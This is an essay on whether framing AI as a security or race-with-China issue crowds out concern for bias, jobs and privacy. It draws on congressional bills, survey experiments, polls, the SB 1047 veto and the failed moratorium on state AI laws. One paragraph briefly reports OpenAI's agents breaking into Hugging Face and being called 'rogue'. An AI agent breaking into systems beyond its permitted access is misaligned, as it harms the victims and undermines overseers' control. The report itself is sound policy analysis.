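The simplest mechanism is a shortage of time. Party leaders in Congress can bring only a few bills to a vote, and a bill that does not pass before the next Congress has to start again. If a cyberattack made it embarrassing to do nothing about hacking, leaders might give the next free slot to a cyber bill, and a bill on automated hiring would wait even though nobody had argued against it. The journalist Jim VandeHei came close to recommending this in September 2026, when Common Dreams quoted him as saying that Congress should "clear everything else" to understand what the AI industry was seeing.

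Congress has limited room for AI legislation. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people familiar with Senate negotiations thought one bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterm elections.

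If security were taking up Congress's time, hearings and votes on other AI harms would become rarer after a security scare and recover as it faded. There are also signs that Congress did little about AI of any kind, which would not produce that pattern. One of Saxena's eleven stalled bills dealt with the most powerful models and would have required outside audits of advanced AI developers. Eric Michael Garcia of *The Independent* complained that Congress had held "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens national security, privacy or employment.

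Security framing can also crowd out other harms by influencing which agencies handle AI. An agency can act only on what the law assigns to it. When officials treat AI as a security matter, they tend to give new duties to security bodies, which hire people who know about weapons and networks and consult the experts they already trust. A woman unfairly rejected for a job by a screening program may then complain to the office in charge of AI and learn that it has no power to help her.

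President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in 2026, makes the kind of assignment the critics have in mind. Legis1 reports that it put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and two federal cybersecurity offices in charge of a clearinghouse for AI vulnerabilities, and called for a classified process to decide which models the order covers. Because that process is classified, a civil-rights lawyer would have trouble finding out how it works. In Congress, one bill would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models, while the rival FRONTIER Act would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) recounts that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors argued AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". But the Commerce Department is not a civil-rights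 agency either, so keeping AI out of the security agencies does not ensure that anyone will look at discrimination.

Giving a job to a security agency does not necessarily take work away from other agencies. The Federal Trade Commission keeps its powers over deceptive products when the National Security Agency starts to study AI hacking. The venue mechanism causes a loss only if the older body loses authority, staff or its superiors' interest, or if lawmakers leave a new problem with a body that cannot deal with it.

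People can also raise other harms in a security venue. In June 2026 a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure heard from an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury noted that Democrats at the hearing emphasized civil liberties, surveillance, privacy and state AI laws. But members can raise subjects in a hearing that their committee cannot legislate on, and the Homeland Security Committee does not write consumer or employment law.

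The last mechanism is a change in what counts as "safety". It begins when speakers use the word mainly for mass death or for dangerous abilities that engineers can test for in a model. Lawmakers and testers then copy this usage into definitions and checklists. A company can pass every check and truthfully report that its model is safe, even though the procedure has no place for other complaints. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that "security" is narrower still, because safety covers harm in general, including from a faulty machine, while security usually implies an attacker. Bias in a hiring program that marks down older applicants would therefore not usually count as a security problem.

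According to Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft bill of June 2026 defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A program that wrongly rejected job applicants would fall outside this definition however many people it rejected, because lost wages are neither an injury nor property damage. If defining risk this way were crowding out other harms, official reports would record fewer kinds of harm while complaints to courts, charities and trade unions continued as before.

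Domino and Weedon add that how people define risk determines who is responsible for it. When people think of risk as a property of the model, they leave it to the laboratories and the experts who evaluate their systems to deal with. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, press reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". The independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, although they described several human decisions that had contributed to the break-in.

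Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* compares this crowding out with police reform in the United States. It draws on Naomi Murakawa's finding that when reformers could no longer challenge state violence itself, they could only ask whether officials had followed proper procedure. Activists who accept "safe AI" as the goal might similarly end up checking safety paperwork, with no way to object to how companies gather data or treat workers. The comparison describes a danger but is not evidence that this has happened to AI campaigners.

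A narrow definition in one law is harmless if other laws cover the harms it leaves out. Aviation regulators, for example, do not investigate whether airlines discriminate in hiring, but employment law still prohibits it. The critics' case is stronger when the narrow law is the only AI law that legislators expect to pass for years, or when it stops states from passing broader ones.

### The reply that concerns reinforce each other

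Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who accused OpenAI of jingoism over its 2025 proposals, thinks people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. He argues that learning about a new danger from AI does not usually make people calmer about the old ones, and if anything makes them more worried about them. He also thinks that most measures that reduce one danger from AI either help with the others or do not affect them. He was defending attention to existential risk, and survey experiments support him on what the public worries about.

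Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has come to agree, even though he belongs to the other camp. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* lists him among the sceptics who consider bias, fraud and corporate power more pressing than hypothetical superintelligence. Narayanan now says he was wrong about distraction. He considers the claim separately for individual opinions and for the coalitions that lobby governments, and thinks events have supported it in neither case. In his view, people worried about safety and people worried about ethics have helped each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, despite being unwilling to work together.

 

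Consumer advocates have made use of security scares. When the large AI companies warned that society had a "limited window" to protect itself, the consumer group Public Citizen replied that a threat serious enough to warrant urgent government action also warrants binding rules, independent oversight and accountability. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), dated 29 July, asks Congress to investigate a security incident and consider stronger laws. It mentions both bad actors and flaws in models that lead to harmful outcomes for citizens.

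The strongest answer to Mowshowitz builds on his own concession that focus can be limited, "especially in political contexts", and that anyone with a fixed pool of resources has to choose. Voters can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a committee has limited time. Concerns could therefore reinforce each other in public opinion and still compete for staff, money and votes.

Mowshowitz also believes that concerns about AI ethics have hurt the cause of existential safety, because the Trump administration turned against the word "safety". If so, one concern can damage another by association, even when the two don't compete for people's time.

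The Great American AI Act offers some support to both sides. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, said that threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce" had arrived, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. Her plan that month, carried by Capitol Releases, combined audits of frontier developers and stronger cyber defences with a requirement that employers disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. Alarm about powerful models may have helped get the layoff rule into a prominent proposal. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, updated only the Commerce-focused portions of the draft, according to Capitol Releases' *What They’re Saying*. Sponsors often split large bills to suit committees, so the narrower bill does not show that security concerns crowded out concern for workers.

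### Share, level and loss

Critics and defenders can look at the same figures and disagree about whether crowding out has happened. Suppose a government testing unit has 40 staff, 10 of whom study discrimination. After a security scare it grows to 80, and all the new posts go to weapons and hacking. The share of staff who study discrimination falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent, but their number stays at 10.

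A critic could say that the unit has halved its commitment to work on discrimination, and a defender could say that it has cut nothing. Neither claim is enough to establish whether there was crowding out, meaning a loss that would not have happened without the focus on security, because that depends on what the unit would otherwise have looked like. The table is based on the assumption that it would have kept a quarter of its staff on discrimination.

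| Size of the unit without the security scare | Staff on discrimination in that case | Actual staff on discrimination | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 | −5 (a gain) |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If the unit would have had *S* staff without the security scare, the scare reduced the number of discrimination posts by *S*/4 − 10. This is a loss only if *S* is more than 40, so the critic has to argue that the unit would have grown past 40 anyway. If ministers would otherwise have cut it to 20 staff, the scare saved five discrimination posts.

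A fall in the level does not prove crowding out either. Suppose the number drops from 10 to 4 because a new government dislikes research on discrimination. If that government would have made the same cut without any security scare, security framing did not cause the drop, even if ministers mentioned security when they announced the cut.

Later studies should therefore measure something specific, such as staff posts, money, hearings or legal duties, and compare it with a credible estimate of what would have happened without the security framing. Since no one can observe that directly, the closest substitutes are a similar agency that did not adopt the framing, a similar AI risk that officials did not label a security matter, or a record long enough to show whether the change began before the framing did. Studies also need to account for other changes at the time, such as a new party in power.

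Researchers also need to check whether the work moved elsewhere. When Britain's technology secretary said the renamed institute would not focus on bias, he told Parliament that his department was addressing it through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*). The public lost nothing if those programmes did equivalent work, but it did lose something if they were smaller or had no access to the newest models.

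This test is hard for critics to meet even if crowding out is common. When lawmakers are too busy with cyberattacks to draft a bill on another harm, there is no record of the bill they would have written. A lack of proof should therefore count against the critics' claim only where researchers have looked at figures that could have revealed a loss of attention to other harms.

### Rules as a cost and rules as a remedy

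Race framing may crowd out other harms more than warnings of catastrophe do, because it gives people a reason to oppose any rule. If the main danger is falling behind China, any rule that takes up engineers' time harms national security. A privacy law, a merger review and a ban on biased hiring software all slow companies down, so the same objection applies to each.

One example is Mark Zuckerberg's prepared claim that breaking up Facebook would help its Chinese rivals. A press photographer captured it in his notes for his 2018 testimony, as AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) recounts. Pillsbury reported that Republicans at the June 2026 hearing emphasized both competition with China and avoiding regulations that could slow American innovation.

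People who warn of an engineered pandemic usually want a rule, such as compulsory testing. Their proposals may use up committee time that a bill on discrimination needed, but they do not imply that the bill is harmful. The proposals may even help the bill by getting legislators used to the idea that the government can inspect AI companies. This fits the 25 texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded, in which regulation came up far more often alongside talk of catastrophe than talk of adversaries.

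The two strands should therefore have different visible effects. Where race framing crowds out other concerns, we would expect legislators to weaken or block rules on harms unrelated to China and to cite competitiveness as the reason. Where catastrophic-misuse framing does so, we would expect new rules that cover only the gravest dangers, while a lack of staff and time delays work on other harms.

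The contrast has exceptions. Anthropic cited the rivalry with China when it asked for government testing and tighter export controls. Warnings of catastrophe can also lead to weaker rules. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the arms-race story and speculation about existential risk have together helped to justify a hurried rollout of military AI, below the reliability standards governments have long applied to nuclear systems. If they are right, security framing can weaken security, since an adversary could exploit an unreliable model in a weapon or a power grid.

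## Does security framing change what the public worries about?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading that AI could end humanity makes people worry less about everyday harms such as biased hiring software. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

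The experiments ran in February and May 2024, with 3,000 participants each, and in June, with 4,800. Half of the May participants were British and everyone else was American. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read five headlines and short introductory texts about existential dangers. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, another read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

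Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Month in 2024 | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
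|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
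| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but they did not make people consistently less concerned about present harms. Six of the seven ratings of present harms rose, though only one rise was statistically significant after the adjustment. The best evidence for distraction is the fall in May, which narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in June, when Hoes and Gilardi had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

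The June results also limit how large any distraction could be. The impact rating rose by 0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15. The true effect therefore probably lies between −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall of more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is unlikely. This applies only to Americans, because the June experiment had no British participants.

The June participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to the problems AI already causes.

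The most important limit is that Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings of extinction rather than talk of a race with China. The existential narrative, which they describe as the fear that advanced AI could escape human control, belongs to neither strand of security framing. Unlike warnings of extinction, race framing gives people a reason to oppose rules, so the two messages could easily have different effects.

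Ratings are also an imperfect measure of attention. A participant can rate job losses eight out of ten before and after reading about extinction, yet stop naming them as the main problem with AI. Agenda-setting research is mostly about how people rank problems. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks, but they tested for distraction using the separate ratings. They also measured the effect of a few headlines in one sitting, whereas people hear politicians and executives talk about AI for months.

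An experiment on individuals also cannot show what happens inside a government. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, concludes that the result is evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

An observational study from late 2023 compared Google searches before and after that spring's warnings about extinction from AI. Interest in well-known critics of AI's present harms mostly held steady or grew. The study's statistical model found a modest negative effect on searches about copyright, but most of its other estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The model also assumed that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe because ChatGPT made people curious about almost everything to do with AI that year.

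### Experiments on rivalry with China

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an arms race in a survey of Americans published in 2019, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

- a senior National Security Council official argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
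- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war;
- the same warning of war appeared with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and how much they agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

Most of the messages changed little, but the article quoting Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Three articles and two statements gave six chances to find an effect, so this one could be due to chance. Musk himself may also have influenced the result, since the article quoting Hawking contained the same warning but did not have the same effect.

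The article about staying ahead of China had no clear effect, but this doesn't show that race framing is harmless. The control group had also read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment tested only whether a second mention added anything. Zhang and Dafoe also didn't ask whether the articles made people care less about other harms from AI.

A May 2024 poll, America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*, found a larger effect with a weaker method. The Republican polling firm McLaughlin & Associates conducted it with Gingrich360, former House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company. The pollsters asked 2,000 registered voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limited its development. They then told the voters that slowing down could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming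 the world leader in AI, and asked whether rapid development at home or Chinese leadership was the greater risk to Americans. After asking whether voters trusted the Communist Party to keep an agreement, they repeated the original question.

Support for limits fell from 66 to 50 per cent, and support for speed rose from 19 to 33 per cent. Much of the change came from the oldest group, baby boomers and older, whose support for speed rose from 14 to 30 per cent. Among the youngest voters, it rose from 34 to 35 per cent.

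The poll had no control group that answered the question twice without hearing about China in between. Some people change their answers anyway, and the second version began with the word "Now", which hints that something should have changed. In the questions in between, voters also heard that slowing down might put China ahead, with no argument against this. A single mention of China in ordinary life would therefore probably cause a smaller fall than the 16 points in the poll. In its advice on using the data, America's New Majority Project said the threat of Chinese leadership could "soften support for restrictions", but acknowledged that rapid development was still a minority position.

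Questions about weapons produce a similar shift. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 39 per cent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). Support rose to 53 per cent when Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first. Worry about AI may not make people more cautious about its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw more risk in AI tended to support military AI more, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

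Newer experiments vary how they present international rivalry, but they measure feelings about foreign technology. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu described a technology to 199 Americans and asked whether the government should encourage or restrict its use. Support for encouraging an advanced technology averaged 3.5 when it was American and 2.6 when it came from a competitor. In a larger project, Cheng (2026) found that messages presenting foreign technology as a national threat made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. These results don't show whether people worry less about AI developed at home, since someone who distrusts a Chinese chatbot can still be angry about what an American one told a teenager.

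No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read about a race with China and then measured their concern about fraud, discrimination or job losses. The test is worth doing because short texts can change opinions about AI regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that Americans' support for regulation fell when they were given positive messages about AI's environmental effects.

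A good test would have four groups. One would read about the race with China, one about AI-assisted weapons and hacking, one about extinction, and one about a subject unrelated to AI or China. Researchers would ask participants to name the most important problem with AI in their own words before showing them any list. Participants would then divide a fixed budget among several risks.

Researchers should also ask about a specific law, such as a ban on biased hiring software. Race framing could leave people just as worried about discrimination but persuade them that a rule against it would put the country too far behind. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings would not capture that effect. Repeating the same questions two weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

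Such an experiment is feasible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each. Detecting a small effect of 0.1 would therefore take 1,600 people per group, or 6,400 across four groups. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited over their three experiments, though researchers would need extra people to make up for those who drop out before the later questions.

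### Wanting the lead and wanting rules

Polls about American leadership in AI can seem to disagree when they mostly measure the same opinion on different scales. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which RAND funded from its own income and philanthropic gifts, reported that 72 per cent of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan organization funded mainly by The Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed 3,488 adults for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In that survey, 43 per cent called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, for a total of 77 per cent, close to RAND's figure.

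RAND concluded that its survey gave a "resounding yes" to whether Americans see AI as a competition they must win. The survey does not quite support this, because RAND asked how much leadership mattered without mentioning anything people might have to give up for it, and people can easily call something important when they don't have to weigh it against anything else.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND inferred that concern about a Chinese lead comes from people's general views of China. If so, race framing may work mainly by connecting AI to an existing distrust of China. This could help explain why 54 per cent of Republicans but 34 per cent of Democrats told Pew that American leadership was extremely or very important.

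Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 79 per cent of people thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The same people answered both questions and the two figures add up to 159 per cent, so at least 59 per cent must have given both answers.

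These answers need not contradict each other. People can hope that American drug companies will outdo foreign ones and still want the government to check that their drugs are safe. Many AI rules, such as requiring a company to keep its chatbot from encouraging self-harm, would also have little effect on the contest with China.

Many people also do not think deregulation is the best way to stay ahead. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter controls on AI, polled voters on which kind of policy they preferred for keeping the lead over China (AIPI, 2025). Export controls and security requirements to slow China down were the choice of 45 per cent, while 25 per cent chose subsidies and lighter regulation to speed America up, and 30 per cent were not sure.

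Answers change more when pollsters make people choose between leading in AI and regulating it. The exact choice can matter too, but two Fox News polls that offered different choices got nearly identical results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported on a poll that set a careful approach against rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported on one that set protecting the public against promoting innovation, without mentioning China.

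Other pollsters asked about losing the lead in AI. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that most voters still chose stricter rules. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarized a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but people were split over whether slowing down was acceptable if it might mean falling behind.

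| Source and date of the poll | What people had to choose between | Result | Who ran or commissioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | Limits or speed, after questions about China | 50% limits, 33% speed | The project itself, with Gingrich360 |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keeping safety rules or developing AI faster | 80% rules, 9% speed | Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project |
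| Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach or staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Fox News |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules or keeping the lead over China | Majority for rules | Change Research, a polling company |
| Balara, May 2026 | Protecting the public or promoting innovation | 80% public, 19% innovation | Fox News |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Slowing down or not falling behind | Split | Politico |

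The polls differ in date, sample and wording, so the table cannot isolate the effect of any one phrase. Still, it suggests that mentioning China matters less than the alternative the pollster offers. Few people object to being careful, and "stricter rules" sounds like something a government can impose while companies keep working. "Slowing down" and "falling behind" both describe a loss. A politician opposing a privacy law would do better to say that it means falling behind than that it means being careful, although both might describe the same law.

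Some of the findings suit their sponsors' interests. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers. In that poll, rules for AI and copyright protection were more popular than the view that American leadership over China was important. Gallup found that four in five Americans would accept slower development. That result is more striking because its sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt chairs, promotes technological competition with China and had little to gain from such a finding.

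In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg used a choice experiment to avoid some of the problems with direct questions. They had 14,239 people in seven countries compare pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. They varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

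People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56 per cent of the time, and those that put innovation first roughly 44 per cent. This gap of about 12 percentage points was about four times as large as the gap favouring government over private authority or the one favouring international over national rules. The preference for safety looks weaker here than in the Fox News polls, where the figure was 80 per cent, partly because people were weighing several features at once and partly because some pairs of proposals had the same objective.

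People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured an international approach to regulating AI. In the two leading AI powers, Chinese participants preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that opinions reflect each country's competitive position, but their experiment did not test this, because none of the proposals mentioned a rival or the risk of falling behind one. Americans were nevertheless among those who most clearly put safety ahead of innovation.

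Polling trends show little sign that talk of an AI race has reduced public support for regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found in October that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation, including 61 per cent of Republicans. Overall support had risen six points since the previous December, while the White House was presenting AI as a race for global dominance. It might have risen further without such talk.

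Everyday concerns remained strong as well. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), from the polling centre AP-NORC, reported that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but people worried more about other people using AI to do harm. Such harm could include a terrorist's biological weapon or a neighbour's fake sexual image, so the result doesn't show whether the public cares more about catastrophic or sub-existential misuse.

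### Which warnings make people want to act

People can worry about a risk without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey used three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This made them choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could have given every message a high score.

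Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to catastrophic-misuse framing, came third. Their scores were modest, and they appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The researchers did not test a message about China.

The method compares messages only with one another, so the lowest-scoring theme might still persuade many people. The wording of individual messages also affected the results. Much of the poor result for mental health came from a single line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Participants who say that a message would make them write to Congress may never do it.

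Trippenbach and colleagues also had a practical purpose, writing that "we need to mobilize at least some groups of the public". Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and another works for a campaign agency. The four take extinction seriously, but think anger about AI's effects on jobs and children could produce laws on testing, audits and liability that would also reduce catastrophic risks. If they are right, people campaigning against catastrophic risks have a reason to publicize everyday harms instead of competing with them for attention.

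They also looked at search data. There were hardly any searches for "AI regulation" after the 2023 statement on extinction or the Bletchley Park summit. Searches rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, and linked his death to a chatbot. The researchers caution that such data are volatile and do not necessarily predict sustained action. But this evidence suggests that a domestic harm drew the public's attention to regulation when years of warnings about catastrophe had not.

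In their earlier survey of five countries, people ranked AI as a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When the public cares little about an issue, politicians have more freedom to follow lobbyists, officials and other insiders. Those insiders may also see AI differently from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than other people did.

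## Does security framing change which laws are made?

Security framing could change laws even if it doesn't change most people's worries. Researchers can't rerun a vote without the speeches that came before it, so they have to infer influence from who used an argument, whether decision-makers repeated it, and whether the outcome followed.

The answer to all of these questions can be yes even if the argument made no difference. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and reviewed earlier research on whether such comments change rules. It cites Carpenter's point that a rule can match a group's wishes without the group having captured the regulator. It also cites Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came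 with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies mention comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. Similarly, a president who mentions China may have decided for other reasons.

The most informative cases are those where politicians changed their position after hearing the security argument, or rejected it even though leaders on their own side supported it.

### The campaign against California's SB 1047

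SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have applied to developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to take precautions against mass-casualty weapons and very costly cyberattacks, use an outside auditor, and be able to shut a model down. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, relied on catastrophic-misuse framing, and many of his opponents relied on race framing.

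According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Fortune (2024) reported that opponents also called the bill vague, feared liability for what customers did with their models, and expected it to hurt start-ups and concentrate power in a few large companies. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up, which made this the worst time for new burdens. But the seven objections in the letter's opening list covered matters such as criminal penalties, civil liability and the treatment of open-source models, and none was about China.

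OpenAI (2024) named China only once in its letter, and used national security mainly to argue about who should regulate. It wrote that federal agencies with the right expertise were best placed to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. It was content for states to deal with hiring bias and deepfakes. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, OpenAI wanted to move regulation of frontier models to another policy venue, the federal government. Congress had passed no binding rules for such models, so the move would have left developers without binding rules for the time being.

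Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed the bill with a version of the crowding-out argument. In a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she called the bill "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks and said it largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, fake sexual images and job losses.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected, much as Lofgren had, that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or using sensitive data. He pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

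Newsom's message never mentions China. He also rejects OpenAI's argument about venue, saying he disagrees with anyone who thinks California has no role in regulating AI's possible effects on national security.

Newsom's veto message gives only the reasons he was willing to publish, and he had spoken more frankly about the industry two weeks earlier. "I want to maintain our dominance," he told a technology conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He may well have meant California's dominance, since he wrote in his veto message that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also said of the bill that "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Facebook and Google had together spent nearly $800,000 in six months lobbying the state about this bill and dozens of other policies.

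The opponents who talked about China got the result they wanted, but Newsom did not repeat their argument, and he had more immediate reasons to protect the industry. The case is therefore weak evidence that framing AI as a race with China affects which laws are made.

### Why the ban on state AI laws failed

The race argument had much more official support in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators later changed the ban so that only states that held back from regulating AI could get federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was making it harder for American companies to compete with China, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). The ban was a top priority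 for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The ban's most effective opponent was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) wrote about harms that states had acted on and Congress had not, without disputing that America was competing with China. Tennessee had protected musicians from AI copies of their voices, Arkansas had acted against sexually explicit AI images of real people, and North Dakota had prohibited using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk people.

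Blackburn counted 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors against the ban, and governors have an interest in keeping their own powers. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress to oppose it. One of them, Megan Garcia, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the ban would let companies sell dangerous products with impunity.

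The ban had more support than the lopsided vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort to pass it, had negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on copying performers' voices. Critics had noticed that even an exempted law might be blocked if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. IAPP reported that Blackburn withdrew less than a day after agreeing to the deal. Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if she had not. Once the deal collapsed, the ban's supporters had little reason to vote to keep it, and Cruz voted to remove it too.

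Four Republican senators had opposed the ban from the start. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and every Democrat was against the ban, so those four were enough to defeat it. Race framing had persuaded most Republican leaders, but it failed because a few members cared more about harms at home and states' rights.

The compromise also suggests which harms are most likely to be neglected when AI policy is framed as a race. Cruz was willing to exempt laws protecting children and musicians, who have public sympathy and organized defenders. Published accounts show no similar offer for laws on biased hiring software. But he would probably have opposed those laws even without a foreign rival, since after the vote he complained of left-wing groups that wanted to use state rules to "mandate woke AI". He also listed China among those who had "hated the moratorium".

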